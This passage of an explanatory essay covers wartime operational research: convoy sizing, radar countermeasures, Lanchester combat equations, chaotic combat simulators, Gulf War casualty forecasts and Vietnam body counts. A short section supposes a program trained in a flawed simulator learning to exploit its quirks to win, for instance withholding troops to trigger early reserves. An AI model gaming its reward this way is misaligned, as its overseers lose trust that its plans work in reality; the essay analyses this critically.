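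Another analyst later provided the explanation. Four convoys might each have 15 merchant ships and 5 escorts spread along a perimeter of 20 miles, or one escort for every 4 miles. Merging them gives 60 merchant ships and 20 escorts. The new convoy covers four times the area, but its perimeter is only twice as long, so the escorts guard 40 miles between them, or 2 miles each. If a U-boat previously had a 40% chance of slipping through, it now has about 20%. If it can sink two ships once inside, regardless of the convoy's size, each attempt sinks an average of 0.8 ships from a small convoy but only 0.4 from the large one.

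A large convoy is also harder to find than several small ones, although its smoke is visible from further away. The chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* in the US Navy report *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) assumes that the range at which a U-boat finds a convoy grows with the cube root of the number of ships. On that assumption, U-boats would find the merged convoy about 1.6 times for every four times they would have found one of the smaller convoys. Each attempt would also do half the damage, so merging the convoys would cut total losses by about 80%.

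Real convoys did not fit this argument exactly. The table shows the results for 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest group faced about a third of the danger of one in the smallest. But the large convoys had hardly more escorts than the small ones, so their escorts were more thinly spread. The figures therefore support the claim that U-boats sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, but they aren't a test of the argument about denser escorts. Other figures suggest that escorts mattered. In pack attacks during 1941 and 1942, each U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships when a convoy had one to four escorts and 0.34 when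 it had ten to fifteen.

Reducing sinkings also did not always increase the cargo delivered, which was what Britain needed. Sternhell and Thorndike gave the example of a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90, because the harbours are more crowded. Each trip then takes 30 days instead of 25, and the same fleet carries a sixth less. Convoys of any size also slowed deliveries. American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of what they could have carried sailing alone, because they had to wait for one another and travel slowly. At the loss rates of early 1942, a convoyed fleet would have taken six or seven months to deliver more in total than ships sailing alone. Whether to use convoys therefore depended partly on how long the war would last.

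### The analysts' share of the victory

In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Dönitz temporarily withdrew from the North Atlantic. Better calculation was only one cause. The Allies also had more escorts, with better-trained crews and better radar, and small aircraft carriers and long-range bombers could now protect convoys in mid-ocean. Codebreaking mattered to both sides. For most of 1942 the Allies could not read the U-boats' radio messages. By July the Germans were reading about 80% of the messages in the main Allied convoy cipher.

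The analysts' work also depended on these other improvements. They advised Coastal Command to concentrate its aircraft on convoys threatened by U-boats, which it could identify only through intercepted signals. They showed the value of long-range aircraft by comparing losses with and without air cover on days when wolf packs were in contact with a convoy. The Allies lost 75 ships on 43 days without air cover and 24 ships on 38 days with it, although the packs were of similar size. The comparison strengthened the case for long-range aircraft, but factories still had to build them and crews had to fly them.

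The rise in kills per attack from 2 or 3% to 40% includes the effects of stronger explosives, new weapons and more experienced crews, so it overstates what the analysts achieved. The Air Ministry credits the section with only a share of it. The predicted rise from 19% to 26% gives a better idea of what a single calculation could add. Aircraft sank 289 U-boats during the war, about 36% of those Germany lost by Walton's figures, so even modest improvements in each attack were worth having.

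### The contest over radar

Most U-boats had to cross the Bay of Biscay on their way from French ports to the Atlantic. The Admiralty could estimate how many were crossing, so the analysts could calculate how many sightings aircraft should make. The expected number of sightings is the area searched multiplied by the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. For instance, aircraft searching a strip 4 miles wide at 150 miles an hour cover 600,000 square miles in 1,000 flying hours. If there is one surfaced boat for every 10,000 square miles, crews should see about 60. If they see only 30, and neither their methods nor the traffic has changed, the Germans may have found a way to detect the aircraft.

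Coastal Command's first radar used waves about 1.5 metres long. In June 1942 its crews began using a powerful searchlight to attack at night. The Germans responded with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar signals and gave a U-boat time to dive. The proportion of crossings that aircraft sighted then fell sharply. In *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, Sternhell and Thorndike warned against attributing the whole drop to Metox, because records from the sea around Trinidad showed little sign that it worked. They thought it might mainly have given U-boat captains the confidence to surface at night again.

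Early in 1943 the Allies introduced radar with 10-centimetre waves, which Metox could not detect. U-boat losses rose, and the Germans spent months pursuing the wrong explanations. *German Search Receivers and Radar* describes how the US Navy followed their theories in decoded radio messages. German technicians first guessed that the radar now made sounds too high for an operator to hear, so they added a visual indicator to Metox. By chance it picked up some aircraft in the Mediterranean, which seemed to confirm the theory for a couple of months. Next they suspected infra-red detectors and covered U-boats with special paint. In August they banned Metox because they feared aircraft were homing in on its emissions. The German air force had captured a 10-centimetre set at Rotterdam in March, but the U-boat command did not realise until September that aircraft were using this kind of radar. Sternhell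 and Thorndike could not explain the delay.

The Allies then made the opposite mistake. When they learned that the Germans had a receiver for 10-centimetre radar, several squadrons switched their radar off. Based on earlier months, analysts calculated that crews flying over the Bay at night should have made 149 contacts between October 1943 and January 1944. The crews saw 46 U-boats and had another 65 radar contacts that were probably U-boats diving. So even if the receiver caused the entire shortfall, aircraft still saw about 31% of the boats they would otherwise have found. Radar normally covered several times as much sea as the human eye, so crews did better to leave it on.

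The most effective German response was to stay under water. From May to early August 1943, aircraft patrolling the Bay and its approaches sank 28 U-boats. Then the boats began crossing submerged by day, and only three were lost in 162 crossings up to the end of October. In 1944 many received a Schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines below the surface. Radar could detect the tube at only about a third of the range at which it could detect a surfaced boat. But boats that stayed submerged were slow, which made it much harder for them to catch a convoy. Sternhell and Thorndike concluded from the campaign as a whole that measures and countermeasures follow one another so constantly that "no other conclusion retains its validity for very long".

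### The attack that never came

The case for large convoys could have failed in the same way, because it assumed that U-boats attacked one at a time and had to get close to the convoy or inside it. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines an alternative tactic that the Royal Navy called "browning", after "firing into the brown", which means shooting into a mass of targets without choosing one. The U-boats would wait on either side of the convoy, about 8,000 yards from its centre, and fire long-range torpedoes together at the whole formation.

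This reverses the effect of the escorts in the earlier calculation, because the attackers no longer have to pass between them. Almost every torpedo crosses the convoy, and its chance of hitting something depends on how much of the view from the side is filled with ships. A convoy with four times as many ships looks only twice as long from the side, so its ships appear twice as densely packed and each torpedo is about twice as likely to hit. Large convoys would still be harder to find. If U-boats found the merged convoy 1.6 times instead of four, but did twice as much damage each time instead of half as much, merging would cut total losses by only about 20%, compared with 80% before.

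Lloyd and colleagues tested the tactic in a computer simulation of convoy SC107, which lost 15 of its 42 merchant ships in November 1942. In the real battle, the 14 U-boats present fired 32 torpedoes over four days and sank 1.07 ships per boat. In the simulation, 16 boats fired 64 torpedoes in about a minute and sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per boat. Each torpedo was about as effective as in the real attack, so the gain came from getting every boat to fire. The failure of many boats to fire was a weakness of the German method. On 17 patrols by ten U-boats in 1942 and 1943, crews fired only 12% of their torpedoes, and another 47% went unused aboard boats whose packs attacked convoys.

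The figure of 1.81 is probably too high, because the simulation starts with both groups of U-boats already in place, although a pack could take 20 hours or more to gather, and the escorts do nothing to stop the first salvo. Lloyd and colleagues justify the second assumption on the grounds that SC107's escorts mostly lacked radar that could detect surfaced boats at night, but the U-boats would not have kept this advantage. They found that the exact timing and spacing of the boats made little difference, and they expect an increase in sinkings of at least some tens of percentage points. They think the tactic could have brought Germany a temporary victory in the Atlantic, deepened Britain's fuel shortage in 1943 and made the Allied recovery that May less sudden, though they don't argue that Germany would have won.

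British analysts had seen the danger early. In a Royal Navy paper of September 1940, they calculated that 70 to 95% of torpedoes fired this way could hit a convoy of 45 ships. A later paper argued that U-boats would do far more damage in groups under a commander on the spot. The American analysts noticed that the number of ships sunk per salvo would keep rising with convoy size if torpedoes had a very long range. The Germans had suitable torpedoes, and their destroyers already used a similar tactic, but their U-boats never adopted it. Dönitz insisted on directing attacks by radio from the shore. Propaganda celebrated captains who slipped inside a convoy and picked off ships one by one, and firing from a distance could have looked cowardly. Germany had good weapons scientists, but nobody there seems to have modelled battles between packs and convoys. Doing so might have shown that salvoes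 did not waste torpedoes.

### Why the calculations worked

The analysts could count something close to what they wanted to achieve. Britain could not keep fighting without imports, so saving a ship or sinking a U-boat usually helped. In Vietnam, by contrast, American commanders counted enemy dead without knowing whether this brought victory closer. Encounters in the Atlantic were also frequent, and analysts could discover a mistake within months from photographs or sinkings. Even so, the wrong depth setting remained in use for two years because nobody had compared it with the records.

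The Allies also benefited from Germany's slowness to adapt. Dönitz also counted ships sunk, but his use of the total hid his problems. He held that it did not matter where a ship was sunk, so when one area became dangerous he moved his boats to another. Walton argues that this was logical but delayed any serious examination of German tactics and equipment. Dönitz did not turn to scientists for ways to improve his U-boats until the summer of 1943, by which time he was clearly losing.

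The calculations had less influence on decisions that extended beyond the Atlantic. Blackett and Williams wanted more heavy bombers for the war against the U-boats, which meant fewer for bombing Germany. John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, valued operational research but objected to the idea that anyone could forecast a battle by "doing sums". McCue, however, judges that the analysts' predictions about the Bay of Biscay were more right than wrong.

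It is less clear whether the analysts changed the allocation of bombers. Walton says that their analysis overcame the resistance, while McCue says that it made no headway and that American insistence on how to use American-built aircraft decided the matter. The Air Ministry's account is closer to McCue's, since the decision in March 1943 was to strengthen the Bay patrols without taking aircraft from the bombing of Germany. The analysts had estimated that a long-range aircraft protecting convoys would save about 16 ships over its working life. But the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, had objected that Britain had promised Stalin it would bomb Germany, and the Cabinet could not work out the consequences of breaking that promise from the number of ships saved.

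## Combat equations and the forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War

The Atlantic analysts learned from tasks that crews repeated every week, but a general planning a land campaign has no such series of trials. He needs a simulator that can roughly predict the outcome of a battle nobody has fought yet. Anyone who hopes to train a machine to command by practice, as programs learned Go, needs one too. Armed forces have been building simulators of land war for decades, and many are based on two short equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916.

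### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester wanted to show why it pays to concentrate forces. Suppose that one side has *x* units and the other has *y*, and that every unit fires aimed shots at enemies who are still fighting. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ay*

d*y*/d*t* = −*bx*

Here *a* is the rate at which one *y* unit destroys *x* units, and *b* is the rate at which one *x* unit destroys *y* units. Multiplying the first equation by *bx* and the second by *ay* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*abxy*. So *bx*(d*x*/d*t*) equals *ay*(d*y*/d*t*), which gives the square law: *bx*² − *ay*² stays constant throughout the battle.

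If 100 units fight 80 equally good ones, *a* and *b* cancel out and the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the smaller side is wiped out, the larger side has the square root of 3,600, or 60 units, left, so it has lost 40 while destroying 80. But if the 80 can fight the 100 in two separate groups of 50, one after the other, they have about 62 left after the first fight and 37 after the second, so the smaller side wins. Numbers also count for more than quality, since a side with half as many units needs each of them to be four times as effective to fight on even terms.

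Lanchester's linear law describes a series of duels, or artillery firing into an area without choosing targets. Losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters, so the right-hand side of both equations contains *xy*, and *bx* − *ay* stays constant. Under this law, 100 units beat 80 with only 20 left, and the smaller side gains nothing by fighting the larger one half at a time. A planner who chose the wrong law would misjudge both the losses in a battle and the value of a manoeuvre.

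### Fitting the equations to battles

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American marines invaded in February 1945. J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle in 1954, and *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the calculation. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at first and 19,000 more within a week, against 21,500 defenders. Engel calculated that each Japanese soldier put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, while each American put about 0.011 Japanese out of action. With those rates, the equations follow American strength closely, with a fit of 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

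That is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody had daily figures for Japanese losses. Engel knew how many defenders there were at the start, assumed that none were left at the end, and used the square law itself to fill in the days between. He also entered the American reinforcements, which account for the biggest jumps in American strength, as known quantities. The linear law also did well, scoring 0.90, and a large range of equations close to the square law scored above 0.99. When Stymfal worked out the American loss rate separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although it is constant in Lanchester's equations.

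Historians later compiled daily records of both sides for two larger battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the tank battle at Kursk in 1943. *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) found that the linear law fitted the Ardennes. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In its best equation, a side's losses depended on its own strength and not on the enemy's, which is odd because the equations are meant to describe how armies destroy each other. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explained why researchers kept getting different answers. None of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well, and many variants fitted about equally badly, so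 small differences in method were enough to change which one fitted best.

Even an excellent fit would not have been a forecast, because Engel calculated his two rates from the same casualties that the equations were supposed to explain. Nobody had those rates before the landing. If a planner had guessed that the two sides' soldiers were equally effective, and had assumed that all 73,000 Americans were ashore from the start, the square law would have predicted about 3,000 American casualties. With Engel's rates, which make each Japanese soldier five times as effective as an American, the same calculation gives about 19,000. The difference depends on how much the caves and tunnels helped the defenders, which planners had to guess.

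People who build military simulations dispute the relevance of these tests. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, call Lanchester's equations largely irrelevant to the US Defense Department's simulations, which also track terrain, prepared defences, exposed flanks and changes of plan. A simulation may use a Lanchester equation for a single local fight, but with rates that change with the situation. They also argue that a simple equation can hold for a whole battle even if it gets the details wrong, just as the gas laws work although molecules are not billiard balls.

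This is a fair defence of the method, but they do not claim the resulting models are accurate. They report a consensus that the department's models of whole campaigns are "severely flawed". The models represented command and intelligence crudely, and human analysts often had to script how the forces would behave. Two of the three, Davis and Blumenthal, had already warned senior officials in a 1990 draft of *The Base of Sand Problem* that the department's whole approach to combat models was "fatally flawed".

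Combat models have also rarely been checked against real battles. The US Army paid for the Ardennes database largely to test its models, and did test one from the early 1970s, which it no longer uses. Lawrence, in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls that test one of the few real validations done outside his own organisation, which has combat models of its own. Nobody has used the Kursk database to validate a full simulation.

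### When extra troops make things worse

A simulator that gets casualties wrong might still be useful if it could show which of two plans is better, and many modellers claim no more than this. A model that ranks plans correctly should never give a side a worse result because that side has more troops. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that even a very simple model can do this.

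Their model contains no randomness. Red's army is larger, Blue's is more effective, and their losses follow the square law. At each step, Blue loses one soldier for every 2,048 Reds, and Red loses one for every 512 Blues. According to *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (Vinyard, 2001), each side also has five reserve blocks of 300 soldiers, and a block arrives 70 steps after the side calls for it.

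| | Calls for reserves when | Withdraws when |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | It has 2.5 or fewer soldiers per Blue, or has lost over 20% of its initial force | It has 1.5 or fewer soldiers per Blue, or has lost over 30% |
| **Blue** | It faces 4 or more Reds per soldier, or has lost over 20% of its initial force | It faces 10 or more Reds per soldier, or has lost over 30% |

If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, the results make sense. Red begins to win when it starts with about 2,800, and it keeps winning with larger starting forces. But if Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800.

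Two cases show how this happens, assuming each side waits for one block of reserves to arrive before calling for another. In the first, Red attacks the 450 Blues with 1,120 soldiers. It has 2.49 soldiers per Blue, so it calls for reserves immediately, and 300 arrive at step 70. When Blue's first reserves arrive at step 222, Red has enough soldiers to outnumber the reinforced Blues by two to one, and it fights on.

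If Red starts with 1,130 soldiers, ten more than before, it has 2.51 for each Blue soldier and does not call for reserves at first. Blue's first reserves arrive at step 245 and cut Red's advantage to 1.51 to one. Red then calls for its own reserves, but they are 70 steps away. Eleven steps later the ratio falls to 1.5 and Red withdraws with all 1,500 of its reserves unused, because the ten extra soldiers delayed its call.

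Every call for reserves changes when the next one will come, so a small difference at the start can grow into a completely different battle. Mathematicians call this chaos. The rules determine the result, but nobody can predict it without knowing the starting numbers exactly, and no army has exact numbers for its enemy.

The rules are arguably unrealistic, since few commanders would retreat with their entire reserve unused. Vinyard describes a 1994 article in which an analyst named Cooper changed the withdrawal rule so that each side counted its reserves as well as the troops already fighting, and the reversals disappeared. But this change fixed one model after someone had noticed the problem, and a large simulation may have thousands of variables. In 2000, analysts reported similar reversals in Vector-in-Command, a model that the US Army used. They checked the program and the data and found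 no mistake in either.

Another possible remedy is to add randomness, since real commanders do not all react at exactly 2.5 to one, and averaging over many slightly different battles might smooth out the reversals. Vinyard averaged 1,000 runs for each pair of starting forces. When he randomised the rates at which soldiers put one another out of action, his measure of the reversals fell by a factor of about 10,000 on average. But some other combinations of random settings made the reversals about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had already warned that the results depend on where modellers put the randomness and how much they add. Modellers therefore need to know something about how real battles vary before randomness will help.

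### Forecasting the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive the Iraqi army out. Over the next six months, officials and scholars estimated how many Americans would die. Many of the estimates came from combat models, so the war became an unusually public test of those models. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the best-known estimates, shown here with the outcome.

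| Forecast of American casualties | Basis | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as reported in September 1990 | Computer models, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| Barry Posen, November | Loss rates in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| Joshua Epstein, December | A combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
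| Central Command medical staff, December | Not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | A qualitative comparison of the armies | Not given | Under 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command, February | Not given | 20,000 in five days | Not given |
| **Outcome** | | **About 615** | **148** |

Only Mearsheimer's forecast was correct, and he used no model. He judged that the American forces were much better than the Iraqi ones. However, his forecast was an upper limit, nearly seven times the number of Americans killed in action. One success in one war also does not show that judgment generally beats calculation. The official figures may have been high partly on purpose, since the military used such estimates to plan for hospital beds and replacement troops, and having too few of either would have been worse than having too many.

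The forecasts also influenced the war plan. The early official estimates were probably based on a head-on attack on the Iraqi defences in Kuwait by a single American army corps and a Marine force. Partly because that attack was expected to cause so many casualties, the Bush administration approved a larger force and a wide sweep around the Iraqi flank. Nobody can know how many Americans would have died in the frontal attack, so the war did not fully test the early estimates. But the change of plan does not excuse the estimates of 20,000 made in December and February, after it was approved.

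Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who had built a combat model from historical battles, left the clearest record of what went wrong. The institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) compares his assumptions with what historians learned later. Dupuy expected 480,000 Iraqi troops to face 435,000 from the coalition. In January 1991 only about 336,000 Iraqis were in and near Kuwait, because many units were below strength and many soldiers were on leave. No forecaster had foreseen that coalition aircraft would then bomb them for 38 days. More than a quarter of the Iraqis deserted and about a tenth became casualties, leaving 200,000 to 220,000 to face a coalition ground force of about 540,000. Dupuy had also underestimated how much more effective the coalition's troops were and how completely they would surprise the Iraqis.

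Even the lowest of his ranges was too high, as he had warned in public before the ground attack began. His estimate of the war's total length was close to the actual 42 days. In March 1991 he put corrected assumptions into the model and got fewer than 500 American casualties for the ground war, which is close to what happened. He didn't publish the details, and the exercise has the same weakness as Engel's fit to Iwo Jima, because he already knew how the war had gone when he corrected the assumptions.

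A government also has to weigh the casualties it expects against what the war will achieve. *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991), published nine days before the bombing began, listed possible American aims, from freeing Kuwait to creating conditions in which the Iraqi ruler, Saddam Hussein, might fall from power. The coalition freed Kuwait, and Saddam stayed in power for another 12 years. President Bush could not have decided from a casualty forecast alone, even a perfect one, whether to stop once Kuwait was free or march on Baghdad.

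### Why so few Americans died

Correcting the number of Iraqi soldiers does not explain the whole error. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, points out that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and that at least 600 of them fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Yet the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its 1967 victory. Better weapons alone do not seem to explain these low losses either. Marines using tanks from the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the Army did using its new M1A1s. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units regularly lost to a highly skilled American force playing an enemy with Soviet-type tanks.

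Biddle argues that American technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. He tested this explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

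Researchers then reconstructed the movements of every vehicle and infantry team, minute by minute, and simulated the battle with some of the conditions changed. They concentrated on two Iraqi errors. The defenders had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and their forward lookouts had failed to warn them of the attack. The researchers also varied the American tanks' thermal sights, which let crews see through the sandstorm, and the coalition's control of the air.

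| American technology | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Sand piles and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Sand piles | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Sand piles and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Sand piles | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Sand piles and no warning | 40 |

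Correcting one error barely helped the Iraqis, because each error gave the Americans a separate way to win. Correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70% of the attacking force. The sand piles stood out on the flat desert and could not stop a tank round, so American crews with thermal sights could destroy the tanks behind them from much farther away than the Iraqis could see. A tank dug in below ground level stays hidden until its crew sees a target, so the fight starts at close range.

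The lack of warning mattered because weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to shelter outside their vehicles, and many tanks were empty when the attack began. American skill also mattered. When the simulated regiment arrived strung out instead of in close formation, it lost more than 25 vehicles, even though the Iraqis still made both errors.

If Biddle is right, the prewar models failed partly because they counted weapons and gave too little weight to how well soldiers used them. Adding a factor for skill would not have been enough, because the same Iraqi mistake could matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on what else went wrong. A forecaster would have had to know whether the Republican Guard would dig in its tanks and whether its lookouts would send a warning.

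Other scholars disagreed. In *The Perfect Enemy*, Mueller complained that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy when they assess a war, and argued that the Iraqis had hardly fought. Many conscripts near the border did hardly fight, but at 73 Easting, Republican Guard infantry kept firing as tanks came within a few hundred metres, and the Iraqis later counterattacked.

Three more replies appeared in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered each in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. He cited one battle in which poorly equipped marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and another in which American tanks won at close range, where he said Iraqi guns could not penetrate their armour. Biddle replied that the marines had been defending, which is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis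 had knocked out four M1A1s in the second battle by hitting their thinner side and rear armour. Thomas Keaney thought air power deserved more of the credit.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had built a theory of war on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation filled only eight of his article's 40 pages and that he had also drawn on histories of the whole war. That is true, but his claim that the causes multiply each other depends heavily on the simulation. Its base case matches a real battle, but no battle was fought that could test the version in which the Iraqis dug in and sounded the alarm. As with the curves for Iwo Jima, many different models could reproduce the known result and give different results for other cases. The desert exercises are separate evidence that skill matters, although they too are simulations. Biddle's account is plausible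 and explains the evidence better than technology alone does, but the figure of almost 50 vehicles depends on the kind of model whose reliability is in question.

### What a machine would learn from such models

A program trained in a simulator is rewarded for winning there, even if the win depends on a flaw in the simulator. In the RAND model, a program commanding Red could learn to leave ten soldiers behind so that its reserves would come early, which would be useless in a real war. More training would not fix this, because a stronger program would find more of these tricks and win more often in the simulator. A human analyst might notice that this move makes no sense, but could miss a similar mistake in a plan involving thousands of units. Go and Stratego programs avoid the problem because their simulators reproduce the rules of the game exactly.

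The usual reply is to train the program in many simulators. Engineers who train robots in simulation often do this, varying friction, weight and lighting between runs so that the robot can't rely on any single setting. A military version could vary the thresholds for calling up reserves, the effects of weapons and the skill of the enemy. A trick that works only when Red calls for help at exactly 2.5 to one would then fail in most runs, and the program would have to find plans that worked under many assumptions. This could produce more cautious and reliable plans than training in any one simulator would.

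It works less well against errors that all the simulators share. The forecasters of 1990 used different methods, models and historical comparisons, but nearly all of them predicted far too many casualties, and none expected 38 days of bombing. A program trained on all of their assumptions would have prepared for a much bloodier war than the one that took place. The designers also have to choose what to vary, and Vinyard's results suggest that a poor choice can make a model's behaviour worse.

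Robot engineers can test their choices on a real robot, but an army may get only one chance in a decade to test its choices in a whole campaign, against an enemy who has also studied the last war.

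## Measuring progress in Vietnam

The 1991 Gulf War ended in six weeks, too soon for anyone to learn from the bad forecasts during it. The main American war in Vietnam ran from 1965 to January 1973, so its leaders had years to notice mistakes. They also had more data than the leaders of any earlier war. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had used operational research at the Ford Motor Company, and he hired analysts from RAND to bring economics, game theory and computing to the Pentagon. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how staff entered field reports into two mainframe computers, in Saigon and Washington, and used the results to allocate resources.

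The United States wanted a stable, non-Communist South Vietnam that could survive without a large American army. Nobody could measure progress towards that goal directly, so officials counted other things.

### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam until 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. The enemy was the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in the South. Dave Palmer, an American officer whose criticism appears in *Crossover Points*, compared this strategy of attrition to killing a tree by plucking its leaves faster than new ones could sprout.

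Historians disagree about how much of Westmoreland's strategy was attrition. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers gave him his goals at a conference in Honolulu in February 1966. Some scholars think those goals put attrition first, but Daddis (2019), in *Planning for a War in Paradise*, argues that they also gave real weight to non-military aims. These included pacification, which meant bringing the countryside under government control through local security and economic aid. Westmoreland may well have wanted both, but attrition was easier to express as a number.

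The estimates available at the time did not show that the crossover point was close. *NIE 14.3 66* estimated in 1966 that the Viet Cong could recruit and train 7,000 to 10,000 men a month in the South, and that another 55,000 to 75,000 would arrive from the North that year. Together, these figures give 139,000 to 195,000 replacements a year. A letter to Johnson published by the State Department includes a forecast of enemy losses of only about 110,000 men in 1967.

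Even that figure depended on a guess about the wounded, whom nobody could count. Military intelligence staff assumed 1.2 seriously wounded men for every man killed, while the writer of the letter preferred the South Vietnamese army's ratio of 2.2. If the 110,000 were all dead or seriously wounded, the staff's ratio implied 50,000 dead, and the higher ratio would raise total losses to 160,000. The estimate of 110,000 is below the range for replacements, while 160,000 is within it. Officials could therefore bring estimated losses closer to the crossover point by changing the assumed ratio of wounded to dead.

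The enemy could also move the crossover point. The intelligence analysts thought Viet Cong losses might exceed southern recruitment by the end of 1967, but warned that the Communists could respond by sending more men from the North. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War*, Westmoreland dismissed worries about manpower reserves and described "an enemy with relatively limited manpower". Secretary of State Dean Rusk later admitted that he had underestimated North Vietnam's determination to continue despite its losses.

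### Counting bodies

American units reported a "body count" of enemy dead after a fight. Dell and Querubin list it among the Army's preferred measures, along with the ratio of enemy to American deaths, the days battalions spent on operations and the ammunition they fired. A unit could raise the last two without meeting the enemy.

Many guerrillas fought part-time near their own villages, and American soldiers could not tell them apart from other villagers. A unit that killed a farmer could therefore report a dead guerrilla, and headquarters had little means of checking. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire. The accusation had "a certain inescapable logic," according to the resulting internal report. The body count hid civilian deaths, and may also have caused some by giving soldiers a reason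 to kill civilians.

Commanders also had to write a report after every significant operation. Pentagon analysts reviewed 77 of these reports from 1966 and could work out how the enemy losses had occurred in only 38% of 9,458 cases. Many of the accounts were vague, so commanders did not necessarily invent the unexplained losses. The overall total may not have been too high, since many Communist soldiers died where their opponents never found them. But even if inflated reports and missing bodies balanced over the whole war, they may not have balanced in a given month or province, and commanders need accurate figures at that scale.

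### Who chose when to fight

The best criticism of attrition came from McNamara's own analysts. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints all 50 issues of a report that the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office circulated from 1967 to 1972. The office sent about 350 copies of each issue to officials and commanders in Washington and Vietnam, and printed their objections.

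In a May 1967 article, analysts asked whether American forces could make an unwilling enemy fight. The analysts classified 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed accounts of each.

| How the fight developed | Number |
|---|---|
| The enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 |
| The enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| The enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
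| Americans were surprised by an enemy in fortified positions | 7 |
| Americans attacked fortified positions they already knew about | 3 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| The two sides met by chance | 4 |

The enemy attacked in 37 of the 56 fights and chose to stand its ground in another 10, together 84% of the total. If its losses became too heavy, it could hide, fire mortars from a distance or return to small guerrilla raids. The analysts concluded that, unless American tactics changed, attrition could not succeed against an enemy who chose whether to fight.

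Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and people who write detailed accounts of battles may prefer dramatic ambushes. But an Army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy started 88% of them. Official statistics hid this pattern because the reporting rules counted any fight in the area of a large allied operation as started by the allies, whoever fired first.

In September 1968 the office ran a different test, using monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. If the Americans and their allies controlled the pace of the war, more allied operations should have meant more enemy deaths. Enemy deaths were almost unrelated to the number of large operations, and moderately related to the number of days that battalions spent on operations. But the number of enemy attacks accounted for about 84% of the variation in enemy deaths and 87% of the variation in American deaths.

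The Army's staff objected that the comparison was unfair because one allied operation might involve a dozen fights, while each enemy attack was counted separately and always involved fighting. They also argued that an army has not gained the initiative if it uses its freedom of action to avoid battle. The first objection weakens the statistics. The Tet offensive of early 1968, when the Communists attacked across South Vietnam and suffered very heavy losses, also weakens them, because a few extreme months can make a correlation look much stronger than it usually is.

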